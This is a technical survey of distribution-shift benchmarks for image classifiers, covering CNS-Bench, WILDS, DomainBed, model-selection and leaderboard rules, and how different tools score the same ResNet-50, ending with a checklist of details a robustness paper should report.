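LAION-C includes corruptions that no camera produces, such as turning a photograph into a mosaic of other photographs, so a high score on it may be a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. *CNS-Bench* raises this objection to simple synthetic corruptions in general. Li and colleagues answer that a model trained on web images has probably already seen every realistic corruption, so only artificial ones can test how it handles something new.

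Their answer is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can classify unfamiliar images, but not to someone choosing a model for a foggy road, who needs accuracy in fog whether or not the model was trained on foggy images. Li and colleagues also found that people and models make different mistakes, and they suspect that some models classify heavily covered objects by the background. At the highest severities, stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object. A model that identifies a boat by the water around it could fail when the boat is on a trailer.

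*CNS-Bench* instead aims for realistic changes with adjustable strength. It uses Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, to produce 14 shifts in style and weather at five severities. For each combination of class and shift, the researchers trained a small adjustment to the generator's weights:

new weights = original weights + s × adjustment

Raising s strengthens the adjustment, for example by adding more snow. The generator applies the adjustment only in the later steps of making an image, after the main shapes have formed, so the object stays roughly the same while its appearance changes. A tester can find the failure point, which is the smallest s at which a classifier gets the image wrong.

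Generated images can also lose the intended object. The benchmark filters them with four checks, two comparing the image with text and two comparing it with the unaltered version, and removes any image that fails at least two. On images that people had labelled, this filter was right 88% of the time, compared with 65% for a filter based only on CLIP's text comparison. The simpler filter wrongly removed 36% of the usable images, many of them difficult, which made a ResNet-50's loss of accuracy look smaller than it was.

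Tests of more than 40 classifiers showed that rankings can change with the type and strength of the shift. Networks that first learned from unlabelled images were also more robust than those first trained on a larger labelled set.

Web-trained models have probably seen realistic snow and cartoons before, so *CNS-Bench* can't show how they handle something new. Its filter also relies partly on CLIP's features. *CNS-Bench* avoided using ImageNet-trained networks in the filter so that it would not favour the ImageNet classifiers being tested, and a test of CLIP would need a different filter for the same reason.

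## Training and model-selection rules in WILDS and DomainBed

The tools described so far score trained classifiers, and most leave the training to each model's developers. A high score can therefore come from a good training method, extra data or careful tuning. WILDS and DomainBed also supply the training images, so researchers can compare training methods on the same data.

WILDS and DomainBed sort their data into domains, which are groups of examples from one source, such as a hospital or a camera. A model is usually trained on some domains and tested on others.

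### WILDS and its official scores

Many earlier studies used shifts that rarely occur in practice, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, wanted shifts that people meet when they put a model to use. They adapted ten datasets with the help of specialists in each field. Four contain online comments, product reviews, program code or molecules, and the other six contain images:

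| Dataset | What the model predicts | What is new in the test | Official score | Comparison score | Score under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species | cameras | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | whether tissue contains a tumour | hospital | average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | laboratory batches | average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
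| GlobalWheat | position of wheat heads | countries | accuracy averaged over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| FMoW | land use in satellite images | later years | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | wealth from satellite images | countries | correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The official scores reflect what matters in each use. Macro F1 gives every species equal weight, so recognising common animals can't make up for missing rare ones. FMoW has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, so an overall average could hide poor results in Africa.

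All the results in the table come from models trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising the average error over the training examples.

The comparison scores are meant to show how much of the loss comes from the shift. A model may do badly in a new country because it can't handle the change, or because the task is harder there for any model. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to tell apart where the plants grow close together. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second GlobalWheat model on data that included some images from the test countries, and scored it only on images from those countries. It reached 63.3%, so difficult photographs alone don't explain the first model's 49.6%. They did the same for RxRx1, FMoW and PovertyMap. For iWildCam they compared scores on familiar cameras with scores on new ones, which is reasonable because they had divided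 323 cameras at random.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift clearly lowered performance. They left out a set of driving scenes, for instance, because moving to new locations made little difference. WILDS therefore can't show how often a change of place or time harms a model's performance.

### Camelyon17 and repeated runs

Camelyon17 contains 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training patches, a fourth supplies patches for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test patches. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies staining as the main source of variation in similar data.

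Ordinary training gave 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital, a gap of 22.9 points. Because the two figures come from different hospitals, some of the gap could come from harder slides at the test hospital.

These figures are averages over several training runs with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the images. The standard deviation between runs was 5.2 points on familiar hospitals and 6.4 on the new one. If two methods each have three runs that vary this much, their averages have to differ by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Because of this variation, WILDS's *Get started*, the project's software guide, advises researchers not to develop a method on Camelyon17 alone. Camelyon17 is also the tissue dataset on which Miller and colleagues found no line relating standard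 and shifted accuracy.

Koh and colleagues also tried three specialised training methods that use the domain labels:

- CORAL pushes the network to produce features with similar averages and correlations in every domain.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features for which the same final layer works best in every domain.
- Group DRO gives most weight to the domain with the highest error.

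On Camelyon17, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO scored 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%, all below ordinary training, though scores varied too much between runs for the smaller differences to be meaningful. The only improvement across the six image datasets was on iWildCam, where CORAL scored 32.8 against 31.0 for ordinary training. On the online comments, where the model has to detect abuse equally well whichever group a comment mentions, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

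### Rules for entering the leaderboard

The WILDS software downloads each dataset with its official split, supplies a default network and calculates the official score. A researcher can compare a new method with the published baselines by changing only the training algorithm.

The leaderboard needs further rules about what entrants may do with the data. MillionTrees' *Submissions*, the rules of a later benchmark that follows WILDS's format, lists these requirements for a standard submission:

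- results from at least three random seeds
- no use of the test set for training or for choosing a model
- an official validation set, used only to choose settings and never added to the training data afterwards
- no other data, labelled or unlabelled
- no averages calculated from the test images while the model runs

Non-standard submissions have to meet only the first two requirements, and the leaderboard distinguishes them from standard ones. The last requirement deals with networks that adapt by recalculating their internal averages on the test images, a case that RobustBench's ban on optimisation loops leaves unclear.

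Entrants to MillionTrees submit predictions, and the organisers calculate the scores. WILDS's evaluation script also works from files of predictions. This prevents scoring errors by entrants, but organisers can't tell from predictions how an entrant trained or chose a model. The WILDS software gives every user the test labels, so compliance with the training rules depends on entrants' honesty. RobustBench's maintainers rerun each model, but that doesn't let them check how it was trained either.

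WILDS 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets. The labelled data and official metrics stayed the same, so older results remain comparable.

It is unclear whether the leaderboard still receives entries. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as January 2024. In July 2026, the website still presented version 2.0 as its update and described WILDS as "under active development".

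### DomainBed's tuning procedure

WILDS fixes the data and offers a default network, but researchers still have to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of each update or the weight of CORAL's penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that differences in this tuning explained many reported improvements. Some researchers didn't report how they chose hyperparameters, so they may have used the test data.

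DomainBed is a testbed that tunes every method in the same way. The first version had nine training methods and seven image datasets, each divided into domains. The domains in PACS are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and those in Terra Incognita are wildlife photographs from different cameras. DomainBed hides one domain at a time, trains on the others and tests on the hidden one.

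The procedure for one method and one hidden domain has four steps:

1. Split the images of every domain at random into 80% and 20%.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters.
3. Train a network with each combination on the larger parts of the training domains.
4. Choose one of the 20 networks by a stated rule and measure its accuracy on the larger part of the hidden domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then repeated the whole study twice with new splits, starting weights and hyperparameters, training 45,900 networks in total. Three runs with the same hyperparameters would show how much the starting weights matter, but not whether a method did well because its search happened to find good hyperparameters.

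Their ordinary training beat the best results they had found in earlier papers on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. As they point out, the specialised methods might also improve with these changes, so the earlier papers were not necessarily wrong about their methods. The comparison that gave all nine methods the same improvements is more informative.

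### How the choice of model decides the result

DomainBed applies three rules for choosing among the 20 networks. Training-domain validation takes the network with the highest accuracy on the 20% set aside from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation keeps back each training domain in turn, scores the hyperparameters on it, and retrains on all the training domains with the best combination. Test-domain validation uses labelled images from the hidden domain itself. Average accuracies over the seven datasets were:

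| Rule for choosing | Ordinary training (%) | IRM (%) | Best specialised method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

MMD, like CORAL, makes features similar across domains. Under each rule, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point.

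The choice of rule made a bigger difference than the choice of method. If a paper tuned IRM on the hidden domain but tuned ordinary training on the training domains, IRM would appear to be 2.2 points better, at 69.2% against 67.0%. When both use the same rule, IRM scores 1.0 or 0.9 points lower or 0.3 points higher, depending on the rule.

Tuning on the hidden domain leaks test information. The 20 networks may do about equally well on familiar images but very differently on new ones, and the hidden domain's labels reveal which network to keep. A hospital that buys a tumour detector before labelling any of its own slides can't choose this way. With unlimited access, a developer could even train on the hidden domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one check for each of the 20 combinations, always at the end of training. They don't regard the resulting scores as a valid benchmark, but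 the scores suggest that a better selection method could gain about 2 points.

The effect is largest on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the label, but the correlation changes between domains. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With test-domain validation, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The likely reason is that a network that ignores colour is less accurate on the training domains, where colour helps, so it does poorly in training-domain validation. IRM could produce better networks for the hidden domain, but identifying them required labels from that domain.

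Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, so whoever proposes the method should specify one.

### Disagreements over validation and baselines

WILDS and DomainBed reach different conclusions about which validation images to use when choosing a model. In DomainBed, images from the training domains gave better results than images from a domain held out of training. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose their models on separate validation domains, such as Camelyon17's fourth hospital, and found that this worked as well as or better than using the training domains. They suggest that the results may differ because WILDS datasets tend to have many similar domains, whereas DomainBed's have a few very different ones.

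DomainBed's results are also weaker evidence against holding out a domain for model selection than the averages suggest. Most of the 3.2-point loss for ordinary training comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. Average accuracy over the other six datasets fell from 69.5% to 68.7%.

The WILDS approach has problems too. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) examined iWildCam and FMoW and found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam, so the model that does best on the validation cameras may not do best on the test cameras. The study also recommends tuning separately for each metric. Small hyperparameter changes raised the baseline considerably, mainly on FMoW, so a new method that beats the published FMoW baseline may do so because of tuning.

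Thorough tuning takes a lot of computing time. Based on the running times in WILDS's guide, training and testing the default model once on all ten datasets takes about 67 hours on one V100 graphics processor. Running three seeds would take about 200 hours, and trying 20 hyperparameter combinations once each would take about eight weeks.

Researchers sometimes shrink DomainBed's hyperparameter search to save compute. *PGrad* (2023), which proposes a training method, follows DomainBed's protocol but draws 2 combinations of hyperparameters instead of 20, from a relatively narrow range. Drawing fewer combinations lowers the chance of finding an unusually good one, but narrowing the range around good values makes each draw better. A reader can't tell which effect is larger, so scores from the two procedures are not strictly comparable, even though both are reported as DomainBed results.

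Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about the datasets themselves, noting that someone who wants to classify cartoons would simply label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test, and WILDS provided one five months later. They also asked whether ordinary training might already be as good as possible on a hidden domain. The GlobalWheat comparison gives a partial answer, since the same network can do much better on the test countries if its training includes some of their images. It is still unknown whether any method can achieve this improvement without those images.

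Whether methods tie may also depend on the kind of shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in 2025 that popular domain generalization benchmarks often lack shifts that make misleading cues fail. Colored MNIST has such a shift, and IRM gained most there when model selection was not the limiting factor.

### Large pretrained networks

DomainBed and several WILDS baselines start from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Starting from a web-trained model such as CLIP would change what the test measures. A held-out domain of sketches is new to a network trained mainly on photographs, but CLIP's training data already includes sketches. A comparison of training methods must therefore also use the same starting network throughout.

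Recent work has tried to improve pretrained networks while leaving most of the network unchanged. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that ordinary training often learns useful features and that much of the failure lies in the final layer. In Waterbirds, one of its test sets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. A network can learn features for both the bird and the background but still rely too much on the background in its final layer.

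Their method freezes the network and retrains only the final layer. It finds the validation images with the largest errors, then adjusts the stored features of some training images until a final layer trained on them does better on those validation images. This takes a few minutes on one GPU. They apply the method to ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP. The experiments use Waterbirds and similar datasets, so they don't overturn the results on WILDS or DomainBed.

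The method would also count as a non-standard submission under rules like those of MillionTrees, because it uses labelled validation images to guide the training itself. An ordinary model could also improve if its developers trained it on those images, so a fair comparison must let both methods use them in the same way.

### ControlledShifts and the movements of road users

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, August 2026) applies fixed splits and common scores to a different task, predicting where cars and other road users will move next. It divides about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in three ways. One test holds back the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, another holds back the 15% with the greatest safety relevance, and the third holds back unusual road layouts. A random split of the same scenes serves as a comparison.

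Each model gets two scores, both ratios of errors. Quality compares the model's error with that of a simple predictor that uses no information about the map or other road users. Stability compares it with the error of the same kind of model trained on the random split, and a value of 1 means that the shift did no harm overall. Using both scores avoids rewarding a poor predictor whose error was already so high that the shift added little to it.

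The stability score can still be high when a model's predictions get worse. In one test, the programme removes irrelevant road users from the held-back scenes. For MTR, the largest of the four main models, four measures of error were 21 to 26% higher on these scenes than on the familiar ones, yet its stability was 0.991. Its predicted collisions fell by 39%, probably because there were fewer road users to hit, and the score averages this fall with the other measures. If the score excluded collisions, MTR's stability would be about 0.93.

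Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split and attributed all the differences they report to the shift. With a single run, they can't separate the effect of the shift from that of the random seed, and on Camelyon17 changing the seed moved accuracy by several points.

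## One ResNet-50 scored by several tools

Comparing the scores that several tools give the same weights shows how much a score depends on the testing alone. The original ResNet-50 appears in the ImageNet-C results table of Hendrycks and Dietterich, in RobustBench's README by Croce and colleagues, and in the testbed of Taori and colleagues.

| | ImageNet-C table | RobustBench | ImageNet testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
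| Name of the weights | ResNet-50 Baseline | Standard_R50 | resnet50 |
| Standard accuracy | 76.15% | 76.72% | 76.13% |
| Corruption score | mCE of 76.7 | 39.48% accuracy | 41.59% accuracy |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Preprocessing of corrupted images | saved at 224 pixels, used as they are | the same, since May 2022 | saved files as in ImageNet-C; in memory, resized and cropped before the damage |
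| Corruptions | 15 saved | 15 saved | 19 saved and 19 in memory |
| Averaging | errors divided by AlexNet's, then averaged | plain average | plain average |

The table leaves out timm, whose result files cover natural shifts but no corruptions.

All three tools probably use the weights that PyTorch published. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) gives their standard accuracy as 76.1%. The ImageNet-C paper gives ResNet-50's error as 23.87%, which exactly matches the testbed's accuracy of 76.13%. Two separately trained networks would rarely agree that closely. RobustBench describes its model only as "standardly trained", so the only evidence that it uses the same weights is its similar score.

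RobustBench's standard accuracy is 0.6 points higher, most likely because it uses a smaller sample. All twelve standard accuracies in its ImageNet corruption table are multiples of 0.02 points, which suggests a sample of 5,000 images. With that many images, chance can move a score near 76% by about 1.2 points either way. The sample isn't easier for every network, since AlexNet scores 56.2% on it and 56.5% on the full set. The README's table for adversarial attacks lists a different standard accuracy for Standard_R50, 76.52%. The difference amounts to ten images and is likely due to software versions.

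### Converting mCE to average accuracy

The corruption scores are harder to compare because one is an mCE and the others are accuracies. For ResNet-50 the conversion is possible, since Hendrycks and Dietterich published its corruption error for each of the 15 corruptions. Multiplying each one by AlexNet's error rate undoes the division in the mCE formula:

- Gaussian noise: 80% of 88.6% is an error rate of 70.9%.
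- Brightness: 57% of 56.5% is an error rate of 32.2%.

The error rates average 61.0% over all 15 corruptions, an accuracy of 39.0%. The published corruption errors are whole numbers and average 76.9 instead of 76.7, so the true accuracy is probably closer to 39.2%.

RobustBench's 39.48% is therefore 0.3 to 0.5 points higher, well within the sampling error of 5,000 photographs. AlexNet's two scores are even closer, at 21.10% from the ImageNet-C figures and 21.12% on RobustBench. The gap for ResNet-50 was larger before RobustBench removed its unnecessary second crop, when the same model scored 38.12%.

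Converting an average accuracy to an exact mCE requires the result for each corruption. Suppose a network's error rate were 10 points lower than ResNet-50's under brightness changes and 10 points higher under impulse noise. Its average accuracy would be the same, but its mCE would be almost 0.5 lower, because mCE gives brightness more weight.

Dividing ResNet-50's average error by AlexNet's only approximates mCE. With RobustBench's figures, it gives 60.52 ÷ 78.88 = 76.7%, which equals the published mCE partly by chance. With the ImageNet-C figures, it gives 77.3%, about 0.4 points more than the proper calculation from the same numbers. If ResNet-50's errors are spread over the corruptions in the same way on both tools, RobustBench's result corresponds to an mCE of about 76.3%.

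### Why the testbed's average is higher

The testbed's 41.59% is about 2.5 points above the average calculated from the ImageNet-C paper. Repeating the calculation for three other networks shows that the gap is not constant:

| Network | 15 saved corruptions, calculated (%) | Testbed average (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21.1 | 21.55 | 0.4 |
| VGG-19 | 29.8 | 32.43 | 2.7 |
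| ResNet-18 | 33.1 | 35.01 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 41.59 | 2.5 |

Subtracting a fixed amount from every testbed score would therefore leave some networks with the wrong scores relative to others. VGG-19 would gain more than 2 points over AlexNet only because the tester used a different set of corruptions.

The gap can come from the testbed's four extra corruptions and from its in-memory versions, which lack the saved files' compression. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* lists AlexNet's errors on the extra four, so their effect on its average can be calculated. Including them raises AlexNet's average on the saved files from 21.1% to 21.9%. This increase is larger than AlexNet's whole gap, so the in-memory versions must have lowered its average slightly.

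For ResNet-50, how much each of the two causes contributes is inferred. If the in-memory versions made no difference, the model would have to score about 51% on the four extra corruptions to reach 41.59% overall. That is possible, since one of the four only changes the strength of colours, but some of the gap may come from the missing compression. The testbed's database stores each condition separately, so anyone could settle the question by averaging only the 15 saved corruptions. If the explanation is right, the result should be close to 39%.

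### Many networks called ResNet-50

The three tools agree fairly well once these choices are taken into account, but only because they seem to use the same weights. "ResNet-50" names an architecture, and its accuracy depends on how it was trained. Wightman and colleagues list a standard accuracy of 75.3% for the original training procedure and 76.1% for PyTorch's. PyTorch's version also changes the architecture slightly by moving one of the steps that shrink the image to a later layer.

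Before 2021, published standard accuracies for ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%. Wightman and colleagues suspected that nobody had tried hard enough to train it well, which would make newer architectures look better by comparison. They kept the PyTorch architecture and the test size of 224 pixels, used no extra data, and changed only the training. Their three recipes differ mainly in length:

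| Training | Passes through the training images | Time on four V100 processors | Standard accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 90 | n/a | 76.1 | n/a |
| A3 | 100 | 15 hours | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| A2 | 300 | 55 hours | 79.8 | 67.9 |
| A1 | 600 | 110 hours | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Better training, from A3 to A1, raised standard accuracy by 2.3 points and accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 2.6. The networks still scored 11.7 to 12.0 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the standard test set, within the range of 11 to 14 that Recht and colleagues had found for older models.

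Some of these differences are so small that confirming them takes repeated runs. Wightman and colleagues trained the A2 network with 100 different random seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points on the validation images and 0.23 on ImageNetV2, so two networks that differ only in their seed can easily be half a point apart on ImageNetV2. The A2 weights they published were slightly lucky, scoring 0.13 points above the average of the 100 runs.

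Newer weights can change corruption scores much more. The ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues tested had an mCE of 67.98, almost 9 points better than the original. One reason may be that all three of Wightman and colleagues' recipes use CutMix and Mixup. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, Mixup alone, which blends two training images into one, raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy under corruptions from 41.59% to 48.2%, while standard accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. CutMix raised accuracy under corruptions by 3.1 points and standard accuracy by 2.5. Both networks were still below the baseline curve on ImageNetV2.

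The testbed classifies Mixup and CutMix as robustness methods, but by 2021 they were part of a training recipe for an ordinary baseline. Anyone adding the newer ResNet-50s to the testbed has to decide whether to group them with the standard models or with the robustness methods. Counting them as standard could raise the baseline curve for corruptions and make every other method look less effective.

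Better standard accuracy doesn't guarantee a better corruption score, even for the same architecture. The testbed contains two versions of a ResNet-50 called FixResNet50, only one of which is adapted to larger test images. The adapted version is more accurate on ordinary photographs (79.0% vs. 77.0%) but less accurate under corruptions (43.3% vs. 44.7%).

The model name in a program may not identify the weights either. PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* introduces another improved training recipe for ResNet-50. It also explains how to use the new weights with the old interface by replacing one download link, after which the usual command for a pretrained "resnet50" loads them. Readers can identify the new weights by their file name, resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth, but not if a paper reports only "pretrained ResNet-50".

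### Comparing a new method with old weights

If researchers combined a new robustness method with a modern training recipe and got an mCE of 66, the result would be 10.7 points better than the original ResNet-50's 76.7, but only 2 points better than the newer weights that Wang and colleagues tested. The 10.7-point gain includes several years' progress in training as well as the effect of the method.

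The same problem affects comparisons of architectures. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) lists an mCE of 68.2 for a ResNet-50 with self-attention, extra layers that adjust how strongly the network uses each of its internal signals. That is 8.5 points better than the original weights, but Wang and colleagues' newer weights reach about the same mCE without the extra layers. Self-attention might improve the newer network too, but only an experiment that trains networks with and without it in the same way could show how much.

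In the ImageNet-C repository's table, four of the nine methods, including training on Stylized ImageNet (69.3), have a worse mCE than those newer weights. Most of these methods were developed when a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy was the normal starting point. The table doesn't show which of them would still help a network that starts at 80%.

A weak baseline can also change which corruptions a method appears to help with. *Counterbalancing Teacher*, whose results are preliminary, started from such a baseline. The table gives four of its corruption errors, where lower is better, beside those of the original weights:

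| Corruption | Its own baseline | With the method | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 69 | 80 |
| Contrast | 79 | 62 | 71 |
| Fog | 75 | 68 | 66 |
| Brightness | 65 | 62 | 57 |

The method improves on its own baseline under noise, contrast, fog and brightness changes. But the original ResNet-50 does better than the improved network on fog and brightness. The gains on noise and contrast are therefore more convincing than the other two, which may only make up for the baseline's weaker training.

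A fair test of a new method needs a baseline trained without it but with the same recipe, images and number of passes. Wightman and colleagues point out that even this can favour one side, because a recipe tuned for one network may not suit another. With their A2 recipe, ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, reached a standard accuracy of 81.8%, and stronger regularisation (measures against fitting the training images too closely) raised it to 82.4%. Researchers who tune their new method should put similar effort into tuning the baseline.

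### What a paper needs to report

Another group can check a robustness score against these tools only if the paper includes enough detail to repeat the test:

- **Weights:** the exact file for the new model and for the baseline, with the training recipe and all training data. Any overlap between the training augmentations and the test corruptions belongs here. RandAugment, for example, is part of all three recipes by Wightman and colleagues and can change brightness and contrast.
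- **Test images:** saved files or corruptions computed in memory, and for ImageNetV2 which selection of photographs and which encoding.
- **Preprocessing:** image size, crop fraction, interpolation and software versions, stated separately for ordinary and corrupted images. Wightman and colleagues test at a crop fraction of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.875. If a tester applied that setting to ImageNet-C's saved files, it would enlarge them and cut off about 9% of the picture, a milder form of RobustBench's old error.
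- **Sample:** the number of photographs and, if it is not the full set, the list of files.
- **Classes:** the possible answers, with a clean score on the same classes.
- **Corruption results:** the error rate for each corruption at each severity, or at least for each corruption. With these 15 numbers, a reader can calculate both mCE and average accuracy. The paper should also name the source of its AlexNet errors.
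- **Repeated runs:** the number of training runs and the spread of their scores, for the baseline as well as the new method.
- **Version of the tool:** the date or release of the code and stored results, because both RobustBench and the testbed have corrected published scores.
- **Baseline curve:** for effective robustness, the models used to fit the curve.

Researchers can also use the original PyTorch ResNet-50 to check their own procedure before they test a new model. It should score about 76.13% on the 50,000 validation images and have an mCE of about 76.7 on ImageNet-C's saved files. If it doesn't, the weights, images or code differ from those used for the published scores. Comparing the error on each of the 15 corruptions with the published value can help find the cause. A difference on every corruption suggests a problem with cropping or labels, while a difference on only one suggests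 a problem with that corruption's images.
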